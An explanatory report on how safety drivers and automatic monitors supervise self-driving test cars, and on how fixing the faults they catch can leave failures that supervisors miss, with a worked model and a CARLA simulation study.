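# Self-driving car road tests: how fixing what safety drivers catch changes the failures that remain

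## How safety drivers supervise and correct a self-driving car

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without help from a person. Before developers let such a car carry passengers on its own, they test it on public roads with a trained safety driver behind the wheel, who watches the automation and takes over when it makes a mistake. Some companies call this person a "safety operator" or "safety monitor".

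Safety drivers prevent crashes and help developers find faults, since a takeover usually indicates that the software did something badly. Engineers fix the problem and release a new version, which the driver then supervises. Developers also find faults in other ways, mainly through simulation, but much of what they learn from the road depends on what one person in the driver's seat notices. If people notice some kinds of error more easily than others, engineers will fix more of those kinds.

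California's legal term for a safety driver is "autonomous vehicle test driver". Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, the test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the automation, and must be able to take physical control at any time. The manufacturer must employ the driver, contract the driver or name the driver as its "designee", and must certify to the DMV that the driver is competent. People who help a car from an office are not test drivers, and the rules define their roles separately.

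### Test cars and driver assistance

Ordinary motorists supervise automation too. Many expensive new cars can stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to keep watch. SAE International, an engineering association that sets standards for the car industry, grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (driving anywhere without help). This kind of driver assistance is Level 2, which means that the feature controls speed and steering under human supervision and may fail without warning. A Level 4 car does all of the driving itself within certain limits, such as a particular city or fair weather, and does not need anyone to step in.

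While a Level 4 car is being tested, someone sits in the driver's seat and does much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman points out that the two kinds of car are hard to tell apart in practice, and that the difference is essentially whether the manufacturer intends to remove the human. Many US state laws cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by calling its robotaxi Level 2, a gap that Koopman calls the "Level 2 Loophole". California's rules partly close this gap by classifying cars by their design goal. If the manufacturer is aiming for Level 3 or above, the car counts as autonomous even with a person monitoring it, and the California DMV may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports or press coverage to determine what the manufacturer is actually building.

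Findings about owners' attention apply only partly to safety drivers, because the people differ more than the cars do. Owners have had little or no training and are on their way somewhere, while safety drivers work shifts with breaks for an employer who records takeovers and wants to know why they happened.

### Who still uses safety drivers in late 2026

Developers usually remove the safety driver in stages. Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, wrote that in new places and conditions, people first drive its cars by hand, then the automation drives with a trained operator on board, and finally the cars run without a driver. California requires a similar order. Manufacturers must test under controlled conditions before using public roads, then test with a safety driver, and then test without one before they can apply for commercial deployment.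 Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

The permit lists of the California DMV (2026) give a good picture of who has got how far, for one state at least. On 23 October 2026, 26 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, among them Aurora, Nvidia and Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary. By 5 November six could test without one: AutoMo, Nuro, Tensor, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. Tesla was not among them. Four companies had permission to go beyond testing and deploy their vehicles. These were Nuro, Waymo, Zoox and Mercedes-Benz, the last only on freeways and highways in daytime at up to 40 mph. (A permit does not prove that a company is out driving.)

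A developer that tests without a driver in one place may still use safety drivers elsewhere. All six of the driverless testers are also on the list of companies that may test with a driver, and Waymo repeats its testing sequence whenever its cars move to a new area.

Robotaxis that Uber runs with the carmaker Lucid, using Nuro's software, have begun driving in the San Francisco area with nobody at the wheel, Moon (2026) reported on 24 November in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Nuro had tested the same model since December 2025, always with a safety operator in the driver's seat except in rehearsals on a closed course in Las Vegas, according to Faisal (2026) in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. Self-driving trucks are further behind. *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* (Dnistran) reports that California lifted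 its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles this year and that by August two companies had permits to test them there, for now with a safety driver.

### What the job is like

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The interviews took place between March and July 2022, when Chinese law still required a human supervisor in every car tested on public roads. The cars and rules have since changed, so the details are out of date, but few other studies have asked safety drivers about their work.

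Most of the 26 drivers had driven taxis, trucks or gig-platform cars, and on average they had 6.8 years of professional driving experience. Few had a technical background. Training lasted from a few weeks to several months and moved from proving grounds to busy city streets. One driver remembered three exams, which about half the group failed. Most said their companies taught them little about how the software worked. On the road they sat alone or with engineers, typically for no more than an hour at a stretch, and some also recorded data or looked after the hardware.

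Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Laboratory studies, by contrast, tend to find that attention drifts when a machine does the driving. Chu and colleagues suggested that regular breaks and unpredictable city traffic might explain the difference, but conceded that the drivers might not have wanted to admit to lapses. That possibility deserves some weight because eight of the drivers said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal.

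Companies gave their drivers conflicting instructions on when to take over. One driver's employer wanted later takeovers so that engineers could see what the car would have done. Another driver's boss told the team to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. The drivers said that in real danger they forgot about company policy and grabbed the wheel, and 21 of the 26 preferred to do so even if the automation might be right. A takeover is therefore stronger evidence that the driver was worried than that the car was about to crash.

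### The repair loop

Suppose a test car approaches a low object in its lane and does not slow down. The company of one driver in the Chinese study had warned that the radar often missed low objects. The failure to slow is a *hazardous behaviour*, something the automation does or fails to do that could cause a crash if nobody intervenes. A *fault* is the flaw in software, training or design that produces the behaviour in certain situations. On roads with no low objects, this fault can have no effect for months.

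The driver sees the car's behaviour but has to guess at the fault. The radar may have missed an object, or it may have detected the object and the planning software treated it as harmless. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a similar example in which bad route planning may come from either the planning software or inaccurate sensor data, and California's public records do not show which, although a developer's own logs could. The car can also behave badly when nothing has broken. Waymo draws on two industry standards, ISO 26262 for hazards that come from malfunctions and ISO/PAS 21448 for hazards in a system that is working as intended. A working radar with a blind spot near the ground would come under ISO/PAS 21448.

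An *intervention* is a takeover by the safety driver, for example by braking, because of what the automation is doing or is about to do. Public statistics usually count *disengagements*, a broader category that includes any switch from automated to manual driving, whether the car or a person starts it. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) sorts disengagements by whether the vehicle started them, the test operator started them, or engineers planned them by deliberately injecting a fault. A disengagement involves no intervention if the car detects its own sensor failure and hands over control, or if the driver switches to manual at the end of the route. On most of the systems in the Chinese study, the automation shut down when the driver took control, but apparently not on all of them, so an intervention need not end the automated mode.

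California has required developers to file yearly disengagement reports. A reported disengagement can begin with a warning from the system or with the driver's judgement that continuing is unsafe, as *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains. Only those that began with the driver's judgement are evidence of how well people catch errors.

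The driver may not notice the object, and if the car passes over it without damage, nobody learns that anything went wrong. The driver may also notice too late. One driver interviewed by Chu and colleagues described situations in which no one could change the outcome in the time available. Another admitted to sometimes letting strange behaviour continue on an empty road out of curiosity. The driver's *coverage* is the share of hazardous behaviours that the driver stops in time. Nobody can calculate it from the interventions alone, because they don't show how many hazardous behaviours the driver failed to stop.

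The car's computers can store sensor readings and pedal positions during a takeover, but a person has to supply the reason for it. *Developing IncidentUI* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes how Nvidia collected these reasons in test cars that carried a co-pilot as well as a driver. Whenever the automation disengaged, a survey appeared on a screen in the car. The co-pilot could also open one by pressing a button after an unexpected manoeuvre. The co-pilot entered the reason and rated the discomfort, both front-to-back and sideways, and Nvidia used the answers to improve the car's perception, mapping and planning. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) also relied on people's explanations, in this case for takeovers from driver assistance. Its 26 participants, all recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week in cars that logged their own data, and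 used a smartphone to record a spoken explanation of each takeover.

The reasons people give can be incomplete or wrong. For example, a record that reads only "braked for obstacle" omits the most useful fact if the obstacle was low. The final version of the Nvidia tool let co-pilots complete surveys after the drive, which is convenient but makes them rely on memory. A safety driver who works alone has no co-pilot to press the button when the car does something odd that doesn't require a takeover. Some of the Chinese drivers kept their theories to themselves because they were not engineers and feared looking foolish.

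Engineers then decide which reported problems to fix first. Waymo described reviewing concerns from every kind of test, ranking them and addressing the highest priorities. It also simulated the moments after a takeover to estimate whether a collision would have happened without it. A fault can remain unfixed even when drivers report it correctly. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the team had reported the same problem at the same intersection several times, but that the car kept making the mistake long afterwards.

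If the low object reaches the top of the list, engineers may change the code, for example so that the car brakes for weaker radar echoes. If the fault is in a part of the system that learned from examples, they may add recordings of low objects and retrain it. Because both repairs are based on particular recorded events, they can fix the recorded case but leave most of the fault in place. The car might then brake for a tyre but still run over a plank. Sometimes the repair fails altogether. A remote engineer told one of the Chinese drivers that the car was ready to try again, but it almost hit an obstacle on the next test.

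Checks on the new version should stop most such failures before they reach the road. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes the regression tests that Uber used at the time. Uber ran every software release through a set of representative road scenarios in simulation, and engineers got an alert if the car failed one that it had previously passed. The weak point is the choice of scenarios, because a set made only from safety drivers' interventions would contain nothing that the drivers had missed. Waymo used a wider set, taking scenarios from road logs in general and from closed-course driving, and building others from scratch. It also seeded its collision tests from crash databases and studies of human drivers. Outsiders can't easily judge how much these extra sources make up for what a driver misses, because Waymo did not disclose the specific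 scenarios and measures.

When the new version goes back on the road, the safety drivers have to get to know it. One driver said it had taken about a year to understand the car properly, but every update can change how the car behaves. Another said the engineers typically passed on only a rough idea of what had changed and could not predict when the car might malfunction. A third recalled an update that brought many strange problems the engineers could not explain. The hazardous behaviours that a vehicle still produces after a round of repairs are its *residual failures*. Drivers start the next shift without a list of these failures, which include old problems that were lost in reporting between drivers and engineers and new ones that arrived with the update.

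## How fixing what drivers catch changes the failures that remain

The failures that remain after a round of repairs tend to be ones that drivers miss. Suppose a test car brakes late for stopped traffic, which almost any driver notices, and sometimes fails to see low objects, which drivers often miss. After a month on the road, the late braking has probably led to many takeovers and a repair, while the trouble with low objects may still be there. If so, the car is safer than before, but the driver catches a smaller share of its failures, despite being just as alert and skilled.

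The effect described here is the part of this fall caused by repairs alone, assuming the driver's chance of catching each kind of error stays the same. Drivers may also get worse at catching every kind of error as errors become rarer, but that is a separate problem.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes the same mechanism for an automatic safety monitor, a separate device that brakes when it senses danger. According to the paper, as the driving software improves, the dangerous situations it still creates may increasingly be ones the monitor cannot handle. The paper includes an example produced in simulation. For human safety drivers, the mechanism is inferred from three premises.

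### The premises

*Some faults are easier to catch than others.* To stop a hazardous behaviour, the driver has to notice it and have time to act, and both depend on what the car is doing wrong. Few people would dispute this, but it isn't clear how much the faults in a real test car differ in how easy they are to catch, and the size of the effect depends on that difference.

A safety driver's coverage therefore depends partly on which errors the car makes. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, made this point about programs that check the output of other programs. A checker either always catches a particular error in a particular situation or never does, so its coverage is an average over the errors the main program makes. They concluded that nobody can define a checker's coverage without assuming a particular main program or a population of possible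 ones. Drivers are less consistent than programs and may catch an error one day and miss it the next, but their coverage is also an average over the errors the car makes.

*Developers hear about caught errors more than about missed ones.* Engineers learn of takeovers and crashes, but they may get no report of a missed error that ends harmlessly. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight pointed out in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that most analyses of software testing assume testers observe every failure, which is rarely true in practice. This imbalance shrinks as a developer finds more harmless misses by other means, such as Nvidia's co-pilot surveys or Waymo's general road logs.

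*Reported faults get fixed.* The argument requires only that engineers fix reported faults more often than unreported ones, which is much easier to believe than that every repair succeeds. Individual faults often remain after they are reported, as did the one at the intersection that the Chinese driver's team kept reporting. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining a car on a situation it handled badly might not work, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* story about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a developer trains one system to do the whole job of driving, and that this can make it hard to find the data that will correct a fault.

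If all three premises hold, faults that are easy for drivers to catch disappear faster than the others, so the average remaining fault is harder to catch than before.

### A model of the repair loop

The model and arithmetic here are this report's own, but they build on older work. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared methods of testing software by how reliable a program is after its testers have fixed the failures they found. The researchers gave each fault a probability of causing a failure in normal use and a probability of being exposed by a test. They also assumed that testers notice every failure that occurs during a test, which a model of safety drivers cannot assume.

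Take a car with many faults. One of them produces a hazardous behaviour *r* times per mile on average. The driver stops the behaviour in time with probability *d*. If the driver misses it, it causes a crash with probability *q*. Engineers discover the fault through either a catch or a crash, so each occurrence reveals it with probability

D = d + (1 − d)q

For a fault with *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the driver catches half of the occurrences and another 5% end in a crash, so *D* = 0.55. The remaining 45% are harmless misses that nobody learns from.

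Now assume that engineers remove each fault completely when they first discover it and add no new ones. They discover a fault at a rate of *rD* per mile. Faults with a higher *rD* than average make up a shrinking share of the hazardous behaviours that survive, and faults with a lower *rD* make up a growing share. Coverage is the average of *d*, weighted by those shares. If *w* is a fault's share, then *w* changes per mile by *w* times the difference between the average *rD* and the fault's own *rD*. Multiplying each of these changes by the fault's *d* and adding them up gives

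change in expected coverage per mile = −Cov(rD, d)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if faults that engineers discover quickly also tend to be faults that drivers catch easily. In that case coverage falls. If all the faults have the same *r* and the same *q*, the formula simplifies to

change in expected coverage per mile = −r(1 − q)Var(d)

where Var(*d*) is the variance of *d*, a measure of how much the faults differ in catchability. Coverage then falls faster when the faults are more varied and when more of the misses end harmlessly.

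### A worked example

Suppose that in every 100,000 miles a car produces 90 hazardous behaviours that are easy for the safety driver to catch (*d* = 0.95) and 10 that are hard (*d* = 0.5). One in ten of the behaviours the driver misses causes a crash. The engineers then fix 90% of the easy behaviours and none of the hard ones, which leaves 9 easy and 10 hard. In the last column of the table, they also fix 73% of the hard ones.

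| Per 100,000 miles | Before repairs | 90% of easy fixed, no hard | 90% of easy fixed, 73% of hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviours | 100 | 19 | 11.7 |
| Interventions | 90.5 | 13.55 | 9.88 |
| Misses | 9.5 | 5.45 | 1.78 |
| Crashes with a safety driver | 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.178 |
| Coverage | 0.905 | 0.713 | 0.847 |
| Crashes predicted from the old coverage | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

When engineers fix only easy behaviours, interventions fall by 85%, but crashes with a safety driver on board fall by only 43%. Without a driver, the car would have had 10 crashes per 100,000 miles before the repairs and only 1.9 after. But the driver was already stopping nearly all of the behaviours the engineers fixed, so fixing them prevents few crashes during testing.

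Reusing the driver's old coverage after the repairs makes the estimated crash rate too low. Before the repairs, the driver missed 9.5% of hazardous behaviours. Applying that figure to the 19 that remain gives 0.18 crashes per 100,000 miles, a third of the true rate. Terrosi and colleagues call this shortcut "illusory" but explain its appeal. If coverage stayed the same, a developer could measure it once and then test only the driving software after each update, which would take far less testing than measuring the whole system's crash rate.

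A real developer would probably make a worse estimate, because it sees only the interventions, not the 19 hazardous behaviours. If it divided 13.55 interventions by the old coverage of 0.905, it would estimate about 15 hazardous behaviours and 0.14 crashes. The true crash rate is almost four times that 0.14.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that engineers fix no hard faults, which is more extreme than what the model assumes. The last column follows the model's rule that engineers fix each fault the first time it is caught, and assumes every fault is equally common. By the time 90% of the easy faults have been fixed, so have 73% of the hard ones, because the driver catches a hard fault half the time and only has to catch it once. Coverage falls to 0.847, and a prediction using the old coverage gives about 60% of the true crash rate, which is still too low, but by a smaller margin.

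The model gives results closer to the middle column if each hard fault is rare. Suppose the 10 hard behaviours come from ten times as many faults, each occurring a tenth as often. When engineers have fixed 90% of the easy faults, they have found only about 12% of the hard ones, and coverage is 0.73. The effect therefore depends on how often each hard fault appears during testing as well as on how often drivers miss it, since even a fault that drivers miss half the time will soon be found if it appears every day.

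Coverage also falls slowly at first. If every fault occurs once per 100,000 miles, the initial drop is about 1.6 percentage points per 100,000 miles, because hard faults are a small share of the total. Coverage falls faster as that share approaches half, but by the time hard faults make up half of those remaining, the total number of faults is down by 99%. A team that removed every fault at first discovery would end up with very few failures, but low coverage of them.

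### When coverage stays level or rises

Coverage does not change if all faults are equally catchable, because repairs then can't leave behind faults that are harder to catch. It also does not change if every miss causes a crash and all faults are equally common, because engineers then learn about every hazardous behaviour from either the driver or the crash. Finding harmless misses in the logs has the same effect without the crashes. A developer that found all of them would discover hard-to-catch faults as quickly as easy ones.

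Coverage rises if the hard faults are common enough. With the numbers in the example, engineers discover a hard fault sooner than an easy one if it occurs more than about 1.7 times as often. Suppose a car passes parked cars too closely on every street. The driver may find the gap difficult to judge and let most of these passes go, but will still report one before long. An easy fault that appears only at one unusual junction could remain for months longer. Engineers then fix the hard fault first, and the remaining faults are easier to catch on average.

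Severity can have the same result. If missed hard behaviours always caused a crash, while missed easy ones still caused one 10% of the time, engineers would discover the hard faults slightly faster than the easy ones, and coverage would rise a little.

Popov and Strigini found a similar ambiguity with software checkers. Their formula for undetected failures contains a covariance between how often the main program fails in a situation and how well the checker does in that situation. They could not say in general whether this covariance is positive or negative, so ignoring it can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For test cars, too, whether coverage rises or falls has to be measured. A fall seems more likely because failures that are easier to catch are more likely to be discovered, but differences in frequency or severity can outweigh this effect.

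### Why the crash rate still falls

Removing a fault lowers the crash rate or leaves it unchanged, even if coverage falls. Each fault adds *r*(1 − *d*)*q* crashes per mile, an amount that is never negative. In every column of the example, the repaired car is safer than the original, with or without a driver.

This holds only if a fix introduces no new failures. Frankl and colleagues counted a change as a "fix" only if it cured some failures and created none. Popov and Strigini likewise found that an improvement is guaranteed to help the whole system only if it corrects some failures without causing others. In their counterexample, a programmer repairs a bug whose failures the checker used to detect, but in doing so introduces one that the checker cannot detect.

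Repairing one fault can introduce another, which Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call "fault reinjection" in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. They argue that to rule this out by road testing alone, a developer would have to reset its test mileage to zero after every bug fix. Sommerville (2008) adds in *Reliability growth models* that the new fault may cause failures more often than the old one did.

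In the worked example, one new hard behaviour undoes the benefit of fixing ten easy ones, because a hard behaviour leads to a crash 5% of the time with the driver on board, compared with 0.5% for an easy one. If the repairs that removed 81 easy behaviours also introduced about 8 hard ones, the supervised crash rate would return to 0.95 per 100,000 miles. Interventions would still be down by 81%, so the repairs would look successful by that measure.

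Even with no new faults, crashes would also return to 0.95 if the driver stopped only half of the 19 remaining behaviours instead of 71%. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that supervising a car safely becomes harder as its automation matures. They want a developer's safety case, the structured argument that its testing is safe enough, to show that people can effectively supervise the kinds of failure the car has, because a low failure rate is not enough.

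### Rare failures and the heavy tail

Testers also tend to find the most common faults early, so later repairs usually bring smaller gains, as Sommerville notes. In a model that Littlewood published in 1980, bugs that cause failures more often likewise tend to show up sooner, according to the summary in *Statistical properties of a system reliability estimator using the Littlewood software reliability model* (Agustin, 2016).

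For self-driving cars, the best-known version of this idea is Koopman's "heavy tail". A distribution of road events has a heavy tail when it includes a huge number of very rare kinds of event that together happen often enough to matter. Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem with two imaginary cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. It meets each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each once every 100 billion miles, so it meets only 1% of them during the test. Fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

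Koopman's example holds even if the safety driver is perfect. In the model, the second car's faults remain because *r* is tiny, whatever the value of *d*. If drivers catch the rare faults as easily as the common ones, coverage does not change. The coverage effect can also occur without rare faults, since drivers could miss the same fault dozens of times on ordinary streets while engineers fixed others.

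Heavy-tail failures and faults that drivers missed call for different searches. The fleet has never had most of the failures in a heavy tail, so reviewing old recordings will not reveal them. Faults that drivers missed may have already occurred many times, and a developer that kept its recordings could look for them there. Driving more miles helps find both, but the second car in Koopman's example would need impractically many.

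A fault can also be both rare and hard to catch, with a low *r* and a low *D*, like the ten-times-rarer hard faults in the worked example. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of light haze, which looks unremarkable to a person but can make a car's perception fail. If such haze is rare, the car seldom fails this way with a safety driver aboard, and when it does, the driver has little reason to expect trouble.

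Engineers who fit curves to test records can mistake one kind of selection for the other. Reliability growth models, which Sommerville describes, are statistical models that use past failures to predict how reliable a system will become with more testing and repair. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied such models to 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's public road tests. A disengagement started by the driver is a failure that the driver caught, so a curve fitted to these events describes the trend in caught failures. It matches the trend in all failures only if coverage holds steady. In the worked example, caught failures fall by 85% while missed ones fall by 43%.

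### The pesticide paradox

Software testers have known about a version of this problem for decades. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) named it the "pesticide paradox". Every method programmers use to find or prevent bugs, Beizer wrote, leaves "a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". The name suggests a farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year and is left with the insects it doesn't kill.

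Koopman, Kane and Black apply the paradox to simulated driving tests. If engineers rerun the same set of simulations and fix bugs until the car passes, they have removed only the bugs that those simulations can expose. The car may still fail in a scenario that differs only slightly from one in the set.

A safety driver who misses an error once may catch it the next time, whereas rerunning a fixed set of simulations will never reveal a bug that none of its scenarios can trigger. Even a driver who misses a certain error half the time will probably catch it within a few occurrences. More driving therefore leaves fewer errors uncaught, except for those that no driver could stop and that never cause a crash in testing. This is why hard-to-catch faults in the model disappear slowly instead of lasting forever.

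Beizer's explanation of why test suites "wear out" also differs from the model. He argues that programmers who get feedback on their bugs learn to make fewer mistakes of the kinds they know about, so better feedback makes the tests become less effective sooner. The paradox therefore applies to bugs that programmers have yet to write as well as to those that survived earlier tests. The model leaves out this learning because it assumes that repairs add no new faults. If car developers learn in the same way, the faults that arrive with each update will also tend to be the kinds that safety drivers miss. Coverage would then fall further than the model predicts, and the guarantee that crashes cannot rise would no longer apply.

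Beizer advised programmers to keep statistics on their bugs, sorted into sensible categories, because otherwise they could not tell how worn out their tests were. A count of interventions is a poor substitute because it does not separate easy catches from narrow ones and includes some unnecessary takeovers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a related gap in the records of automatic safety monitors, some of which show that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A test fleet's intervention count has a more basic gap because it leaves out the driver's misses.

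## A simulation in which better driving made the safety monitor less effective

Nobody can count the hazardous behaviours that a supervisor misses on public roads, but in a simulator researchers can let a car crash, then replay the drive to see whether the supervisor would have prevented it. Terrosi and colleagues did this with an automatic safety monitor and found that it became less effective after further training made the driving software safer. They had found no earlier research on the question.

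### How the experiment worked

The simulated car had a controller and a monitor. The controller was a single neural network that did all the driving, from interpreting sensor data to steering and braking. The monitor was an ordinary program without machine learning, and it had its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor compared two successive scans to estimate how quickly the car was approaching an object, and triggered the emergency brake if the gap became too short.

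The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged. They tested every stage on the same 2,400 scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. From each of the 150 starting points in CARLA's city, they set a route through 15 randomly chosen places. They ran each route at four traffic levels, four times per level with different random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

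Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or finished the route. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions with the monitor on, but enabled the emergency brake only for the last two seconds before the crash. They chose two seconds to allow time to detect the hazard and stop from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If the brake had been enabled for the whole run, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

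In this experiment, coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. It excludes hazardous behaviour that would have ended harmlessly.

The simulation makes the monitor look better than it would in real traffic, because its brake can prevent crashes but never cause them. On a real road, a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. This monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although they may have come in bursts. False alarms matter in practice. In slides from February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues mention a 2018 accident in Arizona in which the safety brake was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behaviour".

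### What happened to coverage

The table gives the results for two of the four traffic levels. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Stage | Default: crashes without monitor | Default: coverage | Default: crashes with monitor | Double vehicles: crashes without monitor | Double vehicles: coverage | Double vehicles: crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
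| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

C2 and C5 were the two best controllers. In default traffic without the monitor, C5 crashed 42% less often than C2. But the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 with C2 to 0.57 with C5, so with the monitor, C5 crashed slightly more often than C2. With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

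With the monitor, the average crash rate across all four traffic levels rose from 0.154 per kilometre for C2 to 0.174 for C5. An engineer who had measured coverage on C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The monitor was still worth having, because every version of the car crashed less with it than without it. C5 with the monitor was also much safer than C1 with the monitor.

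Coverage did not fall steadily as the driving improved. Between C1 and C2, the controller's crash rate in default traffic nearly halved, but coverage stayed at 0.76. Between C2 and C3, the controller got worse and coverage fell anyway. The comparison of C2 with C5 does not show this. A developer that released all five versions would have seen crashes with the monitor jump at C3, when the driving got worse, and then come down on average at C4 and C5. One training step, from C3 to C4, did improve the controller while making the monitored car slightly worse. In traffic with twice as many pedestrians, crashes per kilometre fell from 0.68 to 0.64 without the monitor and rose from 0.204 to 0.218 with it.

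Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, one per run. If nearly every run ended in a crash, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a fall of 14 to 19 points between C2 and C5 is too large to be noise. The 18% rise in crashes is less certain. It would rest on about 150 unprevented crashes for C2 and 240 for C5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The increase in the four-level average is harder to attribute to chance, because crashes rose at every level. But all of these figures come from one training run, and another training run might have produced different results.

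An earlier version of the work, presented in slides in 2021, found a smaller fall. The monitor caught 75% of crashes at C1, 82% at C2 and 74% at C5. The slides emphasized the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and which fell from 0.68 at C1 to 0.28 at C5. Almost all of that fall came from a drop in the share of alerts that were correct, from 63% to 10%, while the share of crashes caught hardly changed. When crashes get rarer but false alarms don't, a smaller share of alerts is correct, so the coefficient can fall sharply even if the monitor catches the same share of crashes.

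### Where the extra crashes came from

With twice as many vehicles, C2 on its own had 0.69 crashes per kilometre, of which the monitor could prevent 0.518 and could not prevent 0.173. For C5, the monitor could prevent 0.306 and could not prevent 0.204. The model of the repair loop assumes that training only removes old failures. If that were true, the rate of crashes the monitor could not prevent could not have risen, so retraining must have done something else as well.

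The most likely explanation is that the training introduced new failures. A neural network does not store its skills separately, so training that corrects the car's behaviour in one situation can change it in another.

The test procedure may also have contributed, because each run ended at the first crash. C2 crashed about every 1.4 km in this traffic and C5 about every 2 km, so C5 reached parts of the routes that C2 seldom reached. If C2 had driven that far, it might also have had some of the crashes that the monitor could not prevent. The researchers could have tested this by starting both controllers at the same points further along the routes. Real test cars also face different conditions as their driving improves, because developers send them to harder places.

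### The theory of a main system and its checker

Popov and Strigini's work on software checkers explains how this could happen. One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of a number, with a checker that raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1. Suppose the right answer is 0.93. If the program returns 1.3, the checker catches the error, but if it returns 0.7, the checker lets it through. Two programs could fail on exactly the same inputs, and the checker might catch every failure of one and none of the other.

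Changing the main program therefore changes the checker's workload, even if the outside world stays the same. Popov and Strigini write that such a change can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, though they think the extremes are unlikely.

Their covariance formula can be written in terms of driving. Let *f* be how often the controller fails in a given situation and *c* the share of those failures that the monitor stops. With averages over all situations, weighted by how often each one comes up,

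uncaught failures = mean(f) × (1 − mean(c)) − Cov(f, c)

A hypothetical car does half its driving on open roads and half on crowded streets. It fails 10 times per 1,000 km on both, and its monitor stops 90% of the failures on open roads and 30% of those on crowded streets. The covariance between the failure rate and the share of failures stopped is zero, and 4 failures per 1,000 km get through. Retraining then cuts failures on open roads to 1 per 1,000 km but raises them on crowded streets to 14. The car now fails 25% less often, at 7.5 times per 1,000 km. But most of its failures happen where the monitor is weak, so the covariance falls to −1.95 and 4.95 failures per 1,000 km get through, 24% more than before. These changes are close to what Terrosi and colleagues measured with twice as many vehicles.

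The example also shows a mistake that Popov and Strigini warn testers about. A tester might measure the monitor's coverage on each type of road, get 90% and 30%, and average the two by mileage. That average is 60% both before and after retraining, but the true coverage falls from 60% to 34%, because it depends on where the car fails, which the mileage average leaves out.

Popov and Strigini were also sceptical of measuring coverage by deliberately inserting faults into a system. They accept the method for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because engineers can produce more of the same faults by exposing the machine to stronger radiation of the same kind. But the software bugs that an engineer inserts may be nothing like the real ones, so the checker's success against them may be unrelated to its success in use. C2's failures would have had the same weakness as a guide to C5's.

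*On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) tested how well simple output checks caught errors in ordinary software, using thousands of programs that contestants had written to the same specifications. The checks helped most with unreliable programs and relatively little with reliable ones. This sample is far larger than five saved versions of one network, but the study compares different people's programs rather than following one program through its repairs. Its results therefore fit the theory but don't show that repairing a program makes its checker less effective.

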